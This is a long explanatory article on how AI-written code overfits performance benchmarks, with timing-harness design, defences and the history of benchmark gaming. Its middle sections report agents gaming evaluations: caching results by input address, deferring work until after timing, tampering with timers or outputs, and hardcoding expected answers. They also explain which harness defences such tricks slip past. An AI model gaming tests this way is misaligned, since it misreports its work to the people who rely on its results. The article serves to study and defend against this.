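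A guard that checks only the shape compares a few integers, so for a kernel that runs for a millisecond, g is practically zero. Guards that check values can take much longer. For a ReLU guard that checks for negative numbers, g is about 0.5, so even if the fast path took no time, the change would save time overall only if arrays without negative numbers accounted for more than half of the old running time.

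The formula assumes that inputs outside the fast path run as fast as before. A kernel that handles every size with settings chosen for one may not meet this condition. If other inputs run at r times their old speed, the last term becomes (1 − p)/r:

S = 1 / (g + p/s + (1 − p)/r)

Suppose a fixed tile size made some multiplications 15.2% faster and the rest 15.7% slower, as far apart as the best and worst tiles in the example above. Without a shape check, the change would reduce total running time only if the faster group took up more than 59% of the old running time. If a shape check sent the other multiplications to the old code, the change would help even if the faster group's share were much smaller. For gains of this size, having a fast fallback matters more than slightly improving the fast path.

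### Profile-guided optimisation

Compilers have long specialised programs to expected inputs, and programmers accept this. In profile-guided optimisation, also called feedback-directed optimisation, a developer compiles a program with extra code that records its behaviour, runs it on a training input, and compiles it again using the record. If the record shows that one branch runs nearly every time, the compiler can place that branch in the main path of execution and move the rarely used code elsewhere. The practice is routine enough that a talk published by LLVM (2025), a widely used compiler project, starts from a program already optimised this way and reports a further gain of 0.5%.

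Profile-guided optimisation resembles benchmark tuning, since both use observed inputs to decide what to make fast. The important difference is that the compiler uses the profile only to estimate which cases are likely, and keeps the code for all of them. If the training input has no missing values, the code that handles them may become slower, but it stays in the program. A badly chosen training input can therefore make the program slower, but it won't change the answers unless the compiler has a bug.

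The loss of speed is a concern, and for years researchers had little idea how large it was. Berube and Amaral (2006) report in *Aestimo* that published studies used either the same input for training and evaluation or one input for each. With several inputs, the results form a table in which S(i, j) is the speedup on input j of a program trained on input i. Using the same input twice gives only S(i, i), which is likely to overstate the method's benefit. Using one input for each purpose gives a single S(i, j), which might be unusually good or bad. Berube and Amaral built a tool that tests a set of inputs to show researchers how much a particular compiler transformation depends on the choice of inputs.

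In *Benchmark Design for Robust Profile-Directed Optimization*, Berube and Amaral compare profile-directed optimization to machine learning from a fixed set of training data. They note that the speed of the resulting code is sensitive to the training set and that researchers had seldom validated their results properly. The same table S(i, j) works for kernels, where i is the shape used for tuning and j is the shape used for timing. KernelBench reports only S(i, i). Lange and colleagues filled in a few of the other cells when they timed their kernels at new shapes.

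Cui and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark shortcuts can look like profile-guided optimisation, since a developer may legitimately study a workload and specialise code for it. They object to code that relies on how the benchmark distributes its inputs, how it checks answers or which answers it expects. Relying on the expected answers or the checking procedure is clearly overfitting. The input distribution is a less clear case, because a profile also summarises the distribution of inputs. Compilers can acceptably use a profile because the program stays correct when the distribution changes, and because a developer chose the training input to resemble real use.

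### Tests for legitimate specialisation

The most basic requirement is a fallback that gives right answers for inputs outside the fast path. The 64-channel kernel does not meet this requirement, although adding a size check would fix it. The ReLU kernel does, because it computes ReLU correctly at every shape except the benchmark's, where it gives wrong answers for negative numbers. Code that will run on other sizes needs a correct fallback, but having one does not show whether the fast path is sound.

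With a stated input domain, we can judge whether each kernel is correct. If the documentation specifies that a kernel accepts exactly 64 channels and any finite values, the 64-channel kernel is correct. The ReLU kernel is incorrect under the equivalent specification for its own shape. The difficulty is deciding which source defines the domain. For the vision transformer, the benchmark's setting implies a dimension of 128, while the reference code's default implies that 512 is also valid. The judges and Zhang and colleagues reached different verdicts largely because they assumed different domains. A task description could state the domain in one sentence, and the kernel could then reject any input outside it instead of returning a wrong answer.

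Neither requirement concerns speed. For speed, Cui and colleagues propose that a gain should remain when the benchmark's contents are replaced with equivalent instances. SPEC, which publishes standard processor benchmarks, similarly requires optimisations to help programs outside its suite. Cui and colleagues' test works well against code that relies on particular keys or stored answers. For code tuned to particular input sizes, the result depends on whether an array of another shape counts as equivalent, and Zhang and colleagues disagree with Lange and colleagues about that.

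It also matters whether the code itself or only the tuning method has to work on new inputs. Cui and colleagues write that the same optimisation idea should keep similar benefits, which could mean running the same code on new inputs or repeating the tuning for them. The kernel with 160-row tiles might do badly at another value of M, but the method that produced it found faster kernels at most of the sizes in its grid. Retuning is a fair test if users will retune as well, as they can when they know the shape before the program starts. If shapes arrive unpredictably with users' requests, the finished code has to be tested on new shapes without retuning. Google DeepMind ran this kind of test on a tile-selection rule from AlphaEvolve, its system that searches for better programs, using matrix shapes left out of the search.

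The remaining test is how often the chosen size occurs in deployment, measured as a share of running time. This share is the p in the cost formula, and without it nobody can tell whether a correct fast path is worth having. Sometimes the program's design fixes some of the sizes. When a language model multiplies its input by a weight matrix, for example, the trained model fixes K and N, while M depends on how many tokens (pieces of text) the server processes together. Specialising to K and N therefore relies on facts that the developers control, whereas specialising to a single M relies on a guess about traffic.

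Such facts can also stop being true. If the developers of an image model move from 64 channels to 128, p falls to zero for a fast path built for 64. If the program checks the size and has a correct fallback, it loses the speedup and spends negligible time on the check. Otherwise, it silently ignores half of the channels.

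## How do repeated timing runs and warm caches inflate a speedup?

*KREX* (2026), a system for timing kernels on shared GPUs, describes KernelBench's method of untimed warm-up runs followed by many timed runs as standard practice, although some harnesses report the median instead of the mean. Repetition removes much of the noise from other programs and changes in clock speed, but it can also mean that every timed call receives an input the program has just processed. Such repeated inputs may be rare in real use, and some code is fast only because of them.

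### Stored results

Memoisation is the reuse of stored results. Suppose a full computation takes 10 milliseconds and returning a stored result takes 0.01. If a harness times 100 calls on one input, it measures one full computation and 99 lookups. The average over all 100 calls is 0.11 milliseconds, so the speedup is 91. If an untimed warm-up call has already stored the result, all 100 calls are lookups and the speedup is 1,000. In deployment, if 5% of calls repeat an earlier input, the average call takes about 9.5 milliseconds and the speedup is about 1.05.

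A harness that reports the median would also give 1,000, even without a warm-up, because 99 of the 100 calls are lookups. Engineers use the median to keep an occasional slow call from distorting the result, but here the median leaves out the only call that performs the computation.

Budanaz and colleagues deliberately relaxed their benchmark's protocol by keeping the inputs fixed, and one answer reached a speedup of 5,309 by reusing a stored sum. The task, s311, adds up an array and comes from TSVC, a collection of loops for testing compilers. The answer, by the model Qwen3.8-27B, stored the sum and returned it whenever the array's address and a few sampled elements matched those of an earlier call. Its speedup on new inputs was 20, so the code was much faster than the baseline even without the stored sum, but repetition had multiplied its score by about 265.

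Checking an array's address and a sample of its elements doesn't reliably show whether the array has changed. To be sure, a program has to read the whole array, which is most of the work of summing it. Comparing the array with a stored copy would mean reading two arrays, which would probably take longer than computing the sum again. Memoising a sum therefore saves time only if the check skips most of the elements, and the program then returns the old sum if a skipped element changes. This would happen constantly in a simulation that updates an array in place. A full check adds proportionally less time to a function that does a lot of arithmetic on each input. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations on 34 million numbers.

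Agents have also stored results without anyone relaxing the rules for them. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) tested an optimising agent on *SOL-ExecBench*, an Nvidia benchmark of 235 GPU programming problems taken from AI models. The agent sometimes computed an output during the correctness check, saved it in a global dictionary under the input's memory address, and then copied it during the timed runs. Some submissions returned a placeholder that did its computation only when the harness compared it with the correct answer, after timing had finished.

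In another case, the program's own output buffer held the stored results. The code recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay them with little overhead, but the recording missed the kernel's work. The recording pass filled the buffer with correct results, and the timed replays then did nothing. This could have been an honest mistake, because the recording was made on a separate queue of GPU work that the kernel's library did not use. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of the agent's submissions for reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the designers did not intend. That figure also covers hidden threads and tampering with the timer, so it doesn't show how often the agent stored results.

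A library has more places to store a result than a single kernel does. Ma and colleagues report that while they were developing SWE-fficiency, some agents tried to cache computations across timing runs. One of the benchmark's scripts hashes the same pandas array of 100,000 integers five times in each of 1,000 repetitions. A patch could therefore store the hashes from the first call and reuse them for the other 4,999.

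### When stored results are a real gain

Memoisation is normal engineering practice when calls repeat in deployment. For example, each request an AI agent sends to a language model usually repeats most of the conversation so far. Budanaz and colleagues note that major providers charge a tenth of the normal input price for cached text.

*Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (2026) measures a similar saving on small devices. A language model computes intermediate values for every token of its prompt before it produces an answer, and the paper's system saves these values to disk. With about 16,000 tokens of context, reloading them made the first token of the answer appear 45 times sooner for a DeepSeek model and 111 times sooner for a Llama model. The system is designed for agents that return to the same context, so users who send a new document each time get none of this gain.

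The formula for fast paths in the previous section also applies here, with repeated calls taking the fast path. If searching the store takes 0.01 milliseconds and a full computation takes 10 milliseconds, memoisation saves time when more than about one call in 1,000 repeats an earlier one. So for a slow function, search time seldom stops memoisation from saving time.

Memory use is a bigger problem. A single stored output of KernelBench's enlarged ReLU task would occupy 6.4 gigabytes. In *Agent Memory Below the Prompt*, the saved file exceeds 3 gigabytes at about 32,000 tokens, and reloading it from disk takes 1,819 milliseconds, compared with 1,264 when the values are still in memory. A program with limited space has to discard old results, so some repeated calls won't find a stored answer. Stored results can also leave less memory for the rest of the program, and a harness that times one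 function won't measure that effect.

Stored results can also go stale. If a result depends on a file or table as well as the function's arguments, the program has to discard it when that file or table changes. A fair measurement includes the time this takes and the time spent looking for results that aren't stored.

### Warm and cold caches

Code that stores no results can still run faster the second time, because the hardware keeps recently used data close to the processor. Each core has small caches between its registers and main memory, and the cores share a larger one. When a program needs a value that is not in a cache, the processor fetches it from further away and keeps a copy, which displaces older data.

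After a warm-up run, the previous section's 17-megabyte array can still be in the H100's shared cache, so the timed runs rarely need to read from main memory. The ReLU task's 6.4-gigabyte array is far too large to fit, so every run has to fetch almost all of it again. Enlarging KernelBench's arrays therefore also reduced the effect of warm caches.

A warm cache speeds up both the old code and the new, so its effect on the speedup depends on what the optimisation changes. Suppose the old code takes 40 microseconds and the new code 20 when the data are in the cache, for a speedup of 2. If a cold cache adds 20 microseconds to both, the speedup is 60/40, or 1.5. Warm timing inflates the result here because it leaves out time that the optimisation doesn't reduce. If the new code fetches less data, so that a cold cache adds only 5 microseconds to its time, the cold speedup is 60/25, or 2.4, and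 warm timing understates the speedup.

In tests by Su and colleagues, back-to-back timing understated the average gain. They timed their 1,000 matrix multiplication kernels both back to back and with random pauses between calls, excluding the pauses from the measured time. Both modes come from MLPerf, a widely used set of machine-learning benchmarks. The average gain over PyTorch's matrix multiplication was 22.0% back to back and 28.7% with pauses. Against the most demanding baseline, it rose from 11.4% to 15.9%. With pauses, the results also varied more from size to size, and the new kernels beat PyTorch at almost as many sizes (899, compared with 902 back to back).

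Su and colleagues say that the GPU's caches can go cold during the pauses. The pauses may also change the GPU's temperature and clock speed, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. It does show that the speedup of the same kernels on the same matrix sizes can depend noticeably on the gaps between calls.

Whether a warm or a cold cache is more realistic depends on the workload. A simulation that updates the same small grid thousands of times runs with a warm cache, so clearing the cache before each step would make its benchmark less realistic. In a large neural network, a layer's input may still be in the cache because the previous layer has just written it, but its weights have probably left the cache since the last pass through the network. A benchmark of that layer's kernel should therefore start with the input in the cache and the weights out of it, which neither back-to-back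 runs nor a full cache flush provides.

Some experiments measure states between a cold and a warm cache. *Residual GPU Cache State on Apple M4 Pro* (2026) describes a test in which a GPU program displaces cached data by passing over a buffer of 0 to 512 mebibytes. A benchmark could do something similar by running a realistic amount of other work between timed calls.

Repeated runs can also distort comparisons between input sizes. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) timed memory reads on a GPU at many matrix sizes, one after another. Read times drifted by 43% over each series of 1,024 measurements, with later reads tending to be faster. The paper attributes this to the cache and the address-translation hardware, which were both still warming up. Plotting those times against matrix size would have made an effect of run order look like an effect of size. Measuring the sizes in random order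 prevents this. If a harness always times the old code first, the new code may also appear faster because the GPU is warmer, so Su and colleagues randomise the order in every iteration.

More caching doesn't always mean more speed. In *Agent Memory Below the Prompt*, a Gemma model with about 1,000 tokens of context took 683 milliseconds to produce its first token when the saved values were already in memory, but 475 milliseconds when it reloaded them from disk. The paper attributes this to an efficient way of reading the file.

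### The numbers in the arrays

Repeated timing also reuses the same array values, which can affect speed even when the program does the same operations. Circuits use energy when bits change between 0 and 1, so the values affect how much power a GPU draws. If the GPU reaches its power limit, it lowers its clock speed and every operation takes longer.

Gregersen, Patel and Choukse found in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* that changing only the values in matrices, not their shapes, could notably change the power used to multiply them. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) attributes this more to how much the values change from one row or column to the next than to the values themselves. Power use rose quickly once more than about 6% of a matrix was random.

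Input values affect speed less than power use. Ujeniya, in a university blog post, reports that multiplication ran fastest on constant matrices and slowest on random ones, because the GPU's average clock speed differed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement on an Nvidia A100 in which the same multiplication ran at 19.4 trillion operations per second with fixed values and 18.6 trillion with random ones, and used 67% more power with the random values. It also cites a study in which power use changed by nearly 40% but running time didn't change. These two results are compatible if only the GPU in the first measurement was at its power limit.

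A 4% difference is trivial beside a speedup of 5,309, but more than a third of the 11.4% average gain that Su and colleagues report against their strongest baseline. Timing the old and new code on the same arrays removes most of the problem. It would be unfair to compare a new kernel's time on an array of zeros with a published time for random data.

### What the defences cost

The table shows the speedup that a program whose only optimisation is storing results would get under different ways of timing 100 calls. As before, a full computation takes 10 milliseconds and returning a stored result takes 0.01 milliseconds. We assume that the program recognises an input by its contents and that no warm-up has filled the store.

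| How the harness times the calls | Mean time per call | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| One input throughout | 0.11 ms | 91 |
| One input, copied to a new address for each call | 0.11 ms | 91 |
| One input, with the cache cleared before each call | about 0.11 ms | about 91 |
| Six inputs in rotation | 0.61 ms | 16 |
| One input, with a new process after every five calls | 2.01 ms | 5 |
| A new input for every call | 10 ms | 1 |

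Using a new input for every call is the only complete defence in the table, provided that the harness also checks the outputs of the timed calls. Otherwise a program could return an old result while the clock is running and compute properly only during the correctness check. A hundred of the ReLU task's arrays would need 640 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of the Nvidia B200 GPU that Lin and colleagues use, so the harness would have to generate them between calls. Generating an array just before a call can leave part of it in the cache, so the harness must then clear the cache for a cold start. New inputs also hide the benefit of legitimate memoisation. If half of the deployed calls repeated an earlier input, the program in the table would be twice as fast in use, but the benchmark would still give it a speedup of 1.

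Budanaz and colleagues generate several draws of the input from secret seeds and rotate through them. Their default is six draws, though their experiments used four. Rotation catches a program that returns the previous call's result, but a program that stored the result for every draw could reuse those results once the rotation started again. The final grading made one warm-up run and five timed runs for each input size, so such a program could have reused at most two results, and the median would still have been the time of a full computation. During the experiments, however, the tool that gave agents feedback reported the fastest of five runs, so one reused result could have made a candidate look much faster.

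They also flag running times that the hardware can't achieve. Their test machine can read at most 5.3 terabytes per second from main memory, and they treat a result as suspect if it implies more than twice that rate. For a task with a gigabyte of data, that means any time below about 94 microseconds. On the CPU, they flag speedups above 2,000, which would have caught the s311 answer. These limits don't catch a store that saves only half of the work, and they can flag correct code that doesn't need to read all of its data, such as a search that stops at the first match. Someone still has to inspect the flagged answers.

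Lin and colleagues' harness combines several defences against programs that reuse stored results. Before every timed run, it copies the inputs and shifts their addresses by 256 bytes, so a program can't look up a result by input address. The shift is a multiple of 16 bytes, so fast vector loads still work. The copies contain the same values, however, so a program could still recognise the inputs by their contents and reuse its results. To catch this, the harness relies on a language model that reads the submitted code, but the disputes over fixed loop limits in the previous section show that such a model's judgements can be contested. Lin and colleagues also concede that their use of PyTorch's memory allocator can disadvantage kernels written outside PyTorch when a task needs more than half of the GPU's memory.

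The same harness clears the cache before each timed run by writing zeros to a 256-megabyte buffer. At the B200's memory speed of 8 terabytes per second, this takes at least 32 microseconds. That is short compared with a kernel that runs for milliseconds, but more than twice the running time of the original KernelBench ReLU task. Each timed run then starts with none of its data in the cache, even data that the previous step of a real program would have left there. Clearing the cache has almost no effect on memoisation, because the stored results remain in main memory.

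Separate processes remove stored results more reliably, but some can survive. Lin and colleagues run each submission in its own process, which stops one submission from affecting another but lets a program keep results between its own timed calls. Ma and colleagues start a new process for every repetition. In the pandas example, each process still makes five calls on the same array, so a patch that stored the hashes could gain a speedup of almost 5. Each process also begins as a copy of a parent that has already created the array, so a patch that computed the hashes when the array was created would move that work outside the timed region. Restarting also puts legitimate code at a disadvantage, since a long-running program may compile its routines or load its tables once and then reuse them. It doesn't reset the hardware either. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* found that the GPU's caches kept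 their state from one process to the next.

Lin and colleagues also lock the B200's clock at 1,500 megahertz, which makes runs easier to reproduce and reduces how much the array's contents affect speed. In normal use, a kernel that draws less power may run at a higher clock speed, but locking the clock hides that advantage.

Timing calls at realistic intervals can reproduce cache state, temperature and clock speed together, without anyone having to choose a level for each. This leaves the harness waiting much of the time, so it collects fewer runs. Su and colleagues take at least 40 seconds for each evaluation, including the warm-up, or about 11 hours for 1,000 matrix sizes. The intervals also have to resemble real traffic. Random pauses are closer to a server's working conditions than back-to-back calls, but a busy server may have no pauses, and it may run other kernels between two calls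 to the same one.

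## How common is overfitting in AI-optimised code, and how much speed is lost when the inputs change?

Recent estimates of the share of AI-optimised code that exploits its benchmark range from about 1% to 30%, mainly because the studies count different things. Most test whether the fast code still gives correct answers on other inputs, or inspect the code for shortcuts. They seldom time the same code on both the benchmark's inputs and new ones, so they show more about how often the code is wrong than about how much speed it loses.

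### Wrong answers on changed inputs

Zhang and colleagues had seven models write kernels for KernelBench's 250 problems, leaving out three whose correct output is always zero. Each model made five attempts at each problem without feedback. A model's score for a problem was the speedup of its fastest correct kernel on an Nvidia H200 GPU. A kernel counted as correct only if its output matched PyTorch's on four versions of the input: the original numbers and the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

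They also made the baseline faster by turning on TF32, which takes one setting. This mode rounds 32-bit numbers so that PyTorch can use the matrix-multiplication units in recent Nvidia GPUs. The original KernelBench baseline leaves it off, so a kernel could score a large speedup just by using TF32.

Together, the changed inputs and the faster baseline cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88. (The average is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n speedups.) Most of this fall came from the faster baseline, not from overfitting. On Level 2, where each problem chains several operations, the faster baseline cut the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the changed inputs then lowered it only to 0.85. The changed inputs mattered more on Level 1, which consists of single operations, where they cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the faster baseline lowered it to 0.90.

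A second experiment supports this interpretation. It used a common 16-bit format, for which PyTorch uses the matrix units by default, so the baseline was already fast. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on Level 2 with the same four versions of the input.

A few extreme kernels can account for much of the fall on Level 1. In a geometric mean over 100 problems, the ReLU kernel's speedup of 374 raises the average by a factor of 374^(1/100), or about 1.06. The average fell from 1.37 to 1.17, which is a drop by a factor of about 1.17. If the kernel that replaced the ReLU kernel ran at PyTorch's speed, this one shortcut would account for more than a third of the fall.

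On 35 of the 250 problems (14%), 26 of them in Level 1, at least one kernel that had passed the original test failed when the inputs changed. Zhang and colleagues count a problem if any of the seven models failed on it, so the average model's failure rate could be anywhere from 2%, if only one model failed on each of the 35 problems, to 14%, if all seven failed on every one. The count also includes honest numerical mistakes, such as the imprecise variance formula.

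GPT-5.5's score fell from 1.37 to 1.17 when incorrect kernels no longer counted. Zhang and colleagues timed kernels only on the original inputs, so this drop doesn't measure how much a correct kernel slows down on different input values.

### Shortcuts found by reading the code

A kernel can pass all four tests and still take a shortcut, so Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 review 453 kernels from five of the tested models. All 453 had passed the tests and beaten the faster baseline. Both judges flagged six kernels. Zhang and colleagues checked these by hand and accepted four (0.9% of the 453) as hacks: the hinge loss, cumulative product, NetVLAD and LSTM kernels.

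That rate depends heavily on how Zhang and colleagues settled disagreements between the judges. Claude alone flagged another 8 kernels and GPT-5.5 alone another 34, so at least one judge flagged 48 of the 453, or 10.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of GPT-5.5's extra flags to edge cases, such as how a kernel handles "not a number" values. The eight that only Claude flagged are harder to dismiss, because the paper describes them as incorrect algebraic simplifications that stay within the tolerance on the test inputs. If so, they depend on the test inputs, whether or not that was intended, and counting them would raise the rate to 2.6%. Both judges had also written some of the kernels under review, so their verdicts should be treated with some caution.

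Reviewers have found much higher rates of overfitting in patches to real software. GSO is a benchmark of 102 tasks from 10 code repositories, each based on a change that made the project faster. An agent succeeds if its patch is correct and at least as fast as that change. The task prompt already includes an instruction not to over-optimise for the given inputs.

*Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, published by GSO's developers in November 2025, describes HackDetector, which uses a language model to judge whether a patch that passes the tests is a genuine optimisation. It reports that up to 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks that passed the tests. Agents took these shortcuts even though every GSO task has a known honest solution, which the post contrasts with ImpossibleBench, where models are given contradictory tasks to see whether they will cheat. GSO later added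 a hack-adjusted leaderboard.

The 30% figure is a maximum across models, so the usual rate is lower. It also includes hacks other than workload overfitting, since the post reports that agents exploited the evaluation infrastructure too. Finding the rate of workload overfitting alone would require sorting the flagged patches by type. The figure also doesn't show how far a model's score would fall if the flagged patches were rejected, because a patch can pass the correctness tests without being fast enough to count as a success.

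PERFOPT-Bench gives more detail on individual cases. Cui and colleagues gave agents 12 slow C programs, ranging over databases, numerical solvers and text processing. They tested seven combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. The agents could see the code and a description of the problem, but not the hidden correctness tests. Cui and colleagues then audited suspicious results and identified seven shortcuts:

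| Framework and model | Shortcut | Speedup after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GPT-5.5 | Produced answers without the computation | 11.9 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | Same, and tampered with the output | 10.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | Bypassed the intended work | 1.1 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.5 | Bypassed the intended work | 1.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | Produced answers without the computation | 13.1 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | Produced answers without the computation | 1.0 |
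| OpenCode, GPT-5.5 | Replaced a file made by the build | Discarded |

The discarded result was a raw speedup of 110× on a climate model. Two of the other six results had raw speedups of 107.9× and 492.8×. After the audit, none of the six was above 13.1×, so those two had been inflated at least 8-fold and 37-fold.

For the six retained cases, Cui and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a stricter task description, which forbade the shortcuts and warned that the final evaluation might use a different benchmark program. Agents read the task description before they start work, so the lower figures most likely come from new code. If so, they show how fast an agent's program runs without the shortcuts, not how much speed the original program loses on new inputs.

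The seven cases make up 8% of the 84 combinations of agent and task. Six of them came from the 24 combinations that involved GPT-5.5, a rate of 25%. These rates are rough because each agent attempted each task only once and one expert reviewed the suspicious results. A shortcut that produced an ordinary-looking 3x speedup might have gone unnoticed.

At most six of the seven cases could be workload overfitting, because replacing a build file has nothing to do with the program's inputs. Producing the expected answers directly usually does depend on the inputs, since the code must rely on some information about what the benchmark tests. The two cases of bypassed work would be overfitting if the skipped work was unnecessary on the benchmark's inputs, but not if the program simply failed to do its job.

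### Averages after results are removed

Auditors usually exclude invalid results, which can make the average of the rest misleading. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the permitted error from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's average speedup on Level 1 rose from 0.90 to 1.25, although no kernel had become faster. The share of problems it solved fell from 99% to 83%, and the stricter test mostly removed operations that add up many numbers. Rounding errors are larger in these operations, and the model's kernels for them were usually slower than PyTorch.

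The comparison of models in PERFOPT-Bench also depends on which tasks each average includes. With the OpenCode framework, GLM-5.1 has the highest average speedup, 9.9, against 9.2 for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.1's average leaves out two tasks where it had no valid result, and no other model using OpenCode got a speedup much above 2 on either. GPT-5.5's average includes both but leaves out the climate model, where its shortcut had been discarded. On the nine tasks where both have valid results, GPT-5.5 averages 13.7 and GLM-5.1 averages 9.8.

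An alternative is to give an invalid result a speedup of 1, as if the agent had changed nothing. This keeps the tasks the same for every model, but it can distort a score such as SWE-fficiency's, which divides each agent's speedup by the reference patch's and takes the harmonic mean. A speedup of 1 gives a very low ratio when the reference patch is much faster, and the harmonic mean weights very low ratios heavily. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, calculate that the worst 10 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in eight public submissions.

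For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 carries 33.6% of the weight in its score. Matching the reference on that task would have raised the score from the published 0.225 to about 0.34, more than double the scores of most other submissions. The score can therefore hide a large difference in ordinary performance because of one bad task, or show a false difference because of one successful shortcut.

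### Gains that disappear when someone times them again

A measured speedup can also fail to carry over because it was small or tied to one machine. Chen and colleagues tested this with 740 reference patches from three benchmarks. Agents have to match these patches, so their speedups ought to be reliable. The team ran each patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, using the benchmarks' original workloads.

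| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the old code in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56% |

Each benchmark has its own rule for what counts as a gain. GSO generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 on every selected test. SWE-fficiency requires the time saved to be more than twice the standard deviation of the new running time. SWE-Perf requires a gain above 5% that a statistical test supports.

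The low figures for GSO and SWE-Perf have different causes. GSO's patches typically halve the running time, and 91 of them ran faster than the old code in every replay. Many tasks failed because they had to meet a strict rule on every test, on every machine, every time. A task with a 95% chance of passing each replay would have only a 54% chance of passing 12 independent ones. The 39 tasks that passed therefore have the most dependable signal, but failing the rule does not mean the gains on the other 63 were imaginary.

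SWE-Perf's gains are much more doubtful. Its results varied less between replays than those of the other two benchmarks, but most of its gains were so close to zero that a small variation could erase them. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because its workloads come from the projects' existing unit tests. Developers mostly write these to check correctness, so an edit that helps with large inputs may make no visible difference to how long they take. On such tasks, an agent can appear to gain or lose a few percent without having made any meaningful change.

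This audit tests only reference patches and changes only the hardware, so it doesn't measure how often agents overfit, but it does help to interpret their scores. At least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the reference patch on 384 of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose reference patches passed every replay. These successes are unlikely to be timing noise. However, they were measured on the benchmark's own workload, so they don't show whether the winning patches would be as fast on another.

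### Gains that the benchmark's inputs hide

Changing the inputs can also increase a speedup. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks of short Python functions: EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury. Each of the 1,538 tasks comes with an ordinary solution and one that the benchmark presents as faster. When Le and colleagues ran both solutions 30 times on the original tests, only 94 of the supposedly faster solutions (6.11%) were statistically significantly faster.

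Even some of those 94 may have appeared faster only by chance. If none of the 1,538 pairs really differed, a one-sided test at the usual 5% threshold would still be expected to identify about 77 solutions as faster, unless it was corrected for the number of comparisons.

Two of the researchers read a sample of 308 of the rest to find out why they showed no difference. In 99 of them, the "faster" solution contained no change that should affect speed. One Mercury solution, for example, only reordered some conditions. EffiBench and Mercury had reported times from a single run, in which noise can easily make one of two equivalent programs look faster.

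The other 209 contained changes that should have helped, such as a better algorithm, but the test inputs were too small to show the speedup. For example, if one function takes n³ steps and another takes n², then for n = 4 they take 64 and 16 steps, and both finish almost instantly. For n = 1,000, the second function takes a thousandth as many steps as the first. A benchmark that uses only n = 4 therefore understates the speedup on large inputs.

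Le and colleagues then used language models to write more demanding tests for 1,345 tasks on which the original tests had shown no significant difference. The supposedly faster solution was significantly faster on 342 of these tasks (25.4%) with tests written by GPT-4o, and on 24.0% with tests written by DeepSeek-V3.1. When the team retested code by three more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the stronger tests showed significant improvements in 22.2% of cases.

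These results show that the original workloads missed real differences, but the new tests are not a neutral replacement, because the language models wrote them specifically to bring out a difference in speed. If users rarely send the large or awkward inputs that reveal this difference, the new tests will overstate the speed gain in practice.

The age of the code also limits what this audit shows about current AI systems. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote EffiBench's supposedly faster solutions, which make up 1,000 of the 1,538. People wrote or submitted most of the others. The 6.11% therefore describes the benchmarks rather than the success rate of AI optimisation.

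### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It would be convenient to combine the counts of shortcuts into one rate, but they have different denominators and different ways of choosing cases.

| Source of the rate | Result | What it covers | How cases were decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, changed inputs | 35 of 250 problems | Problems on which any of seven models failed | Correctness on four versions of the input |
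| Zhang and colleagues, code review | 4 of 453 kernels | Fast kernels that had passed those tests | Agreement of two language models, then a check by hand |
| HackDetector | Up to 30% of attempts | The model with the highest rate | A language model |
| Cui and colleagues | 7 of 84 results | Suspicious results only | One expert |

The 0.9% from the code review (4 of 453 kernels) is what remained after the hidden inputs had removed the most obvious shortcuts. Cui and colleagues' 8% (7 of 84) includes obvious shortcuts but may leave out inconspicuous ones. Pooling the two samples would give 2%, but that figure would mostly depend on how many kernels one group reviewed.

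The definitions also differ. For example, Zhang and colleagues accept the 64-channel kernel, but other reviewers might not. HackDetector's rate includes attacks on the evaluation infrastructure, as does the 14.5% that Lin and colleagues reported for their agent. Zhang and colleagues' first count includes honest numerical mistakes. A model could therefore have a high rate on one measure and a low rate on another.

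None of these rates can be converted into lost speed. Measuring that loss requires timing the same finished program on the benchmark's workload and on a different one. Budanaz and colleagues did this with the s311 answer, and Lange and colleagues did it with three kernels, but that is too few programs to estimate an average loss. The s311 answer lost nearly all of its speedup, but it is known because its score was so extreme.

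## How did processor, database and machine-learning benchmarks deal with it?

Engineers were fitting code to benchmarks long before language models could write code. In the 1980s, computer buyers relied on Dhrystone, a small test program. Slater (1992) wrote in an editorial that compiler writers had found ways to speed up Dhrystone that did little for most other applications. A second version blocked some of these tricks, but five years later many companies still quoted results from the first version because it gave higher scores.

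### matrix300

SPEC, a consortium founded in 1988, released its first suite of ten programs in October 1989. To score a computer on each program, SPEC divided the running time of an older machine, the VAX-11/780, by the computer's running time. The overall score was the geometric mean of the ten scores. One of the programs, matrix300, only multiplied matrices. It spent 99% of its running time in a single line of code, according to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement.

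That line multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Multiplying two 300 × 300 matrices runs the line 300³, or 27 million, times, using two numbers each time, or 54 million in all. At eight bytes per number, one matrix takes up 720 kilobytes. Most workstation caches at the time couldn't hold that much, so many of the numbers had to come from main memory.

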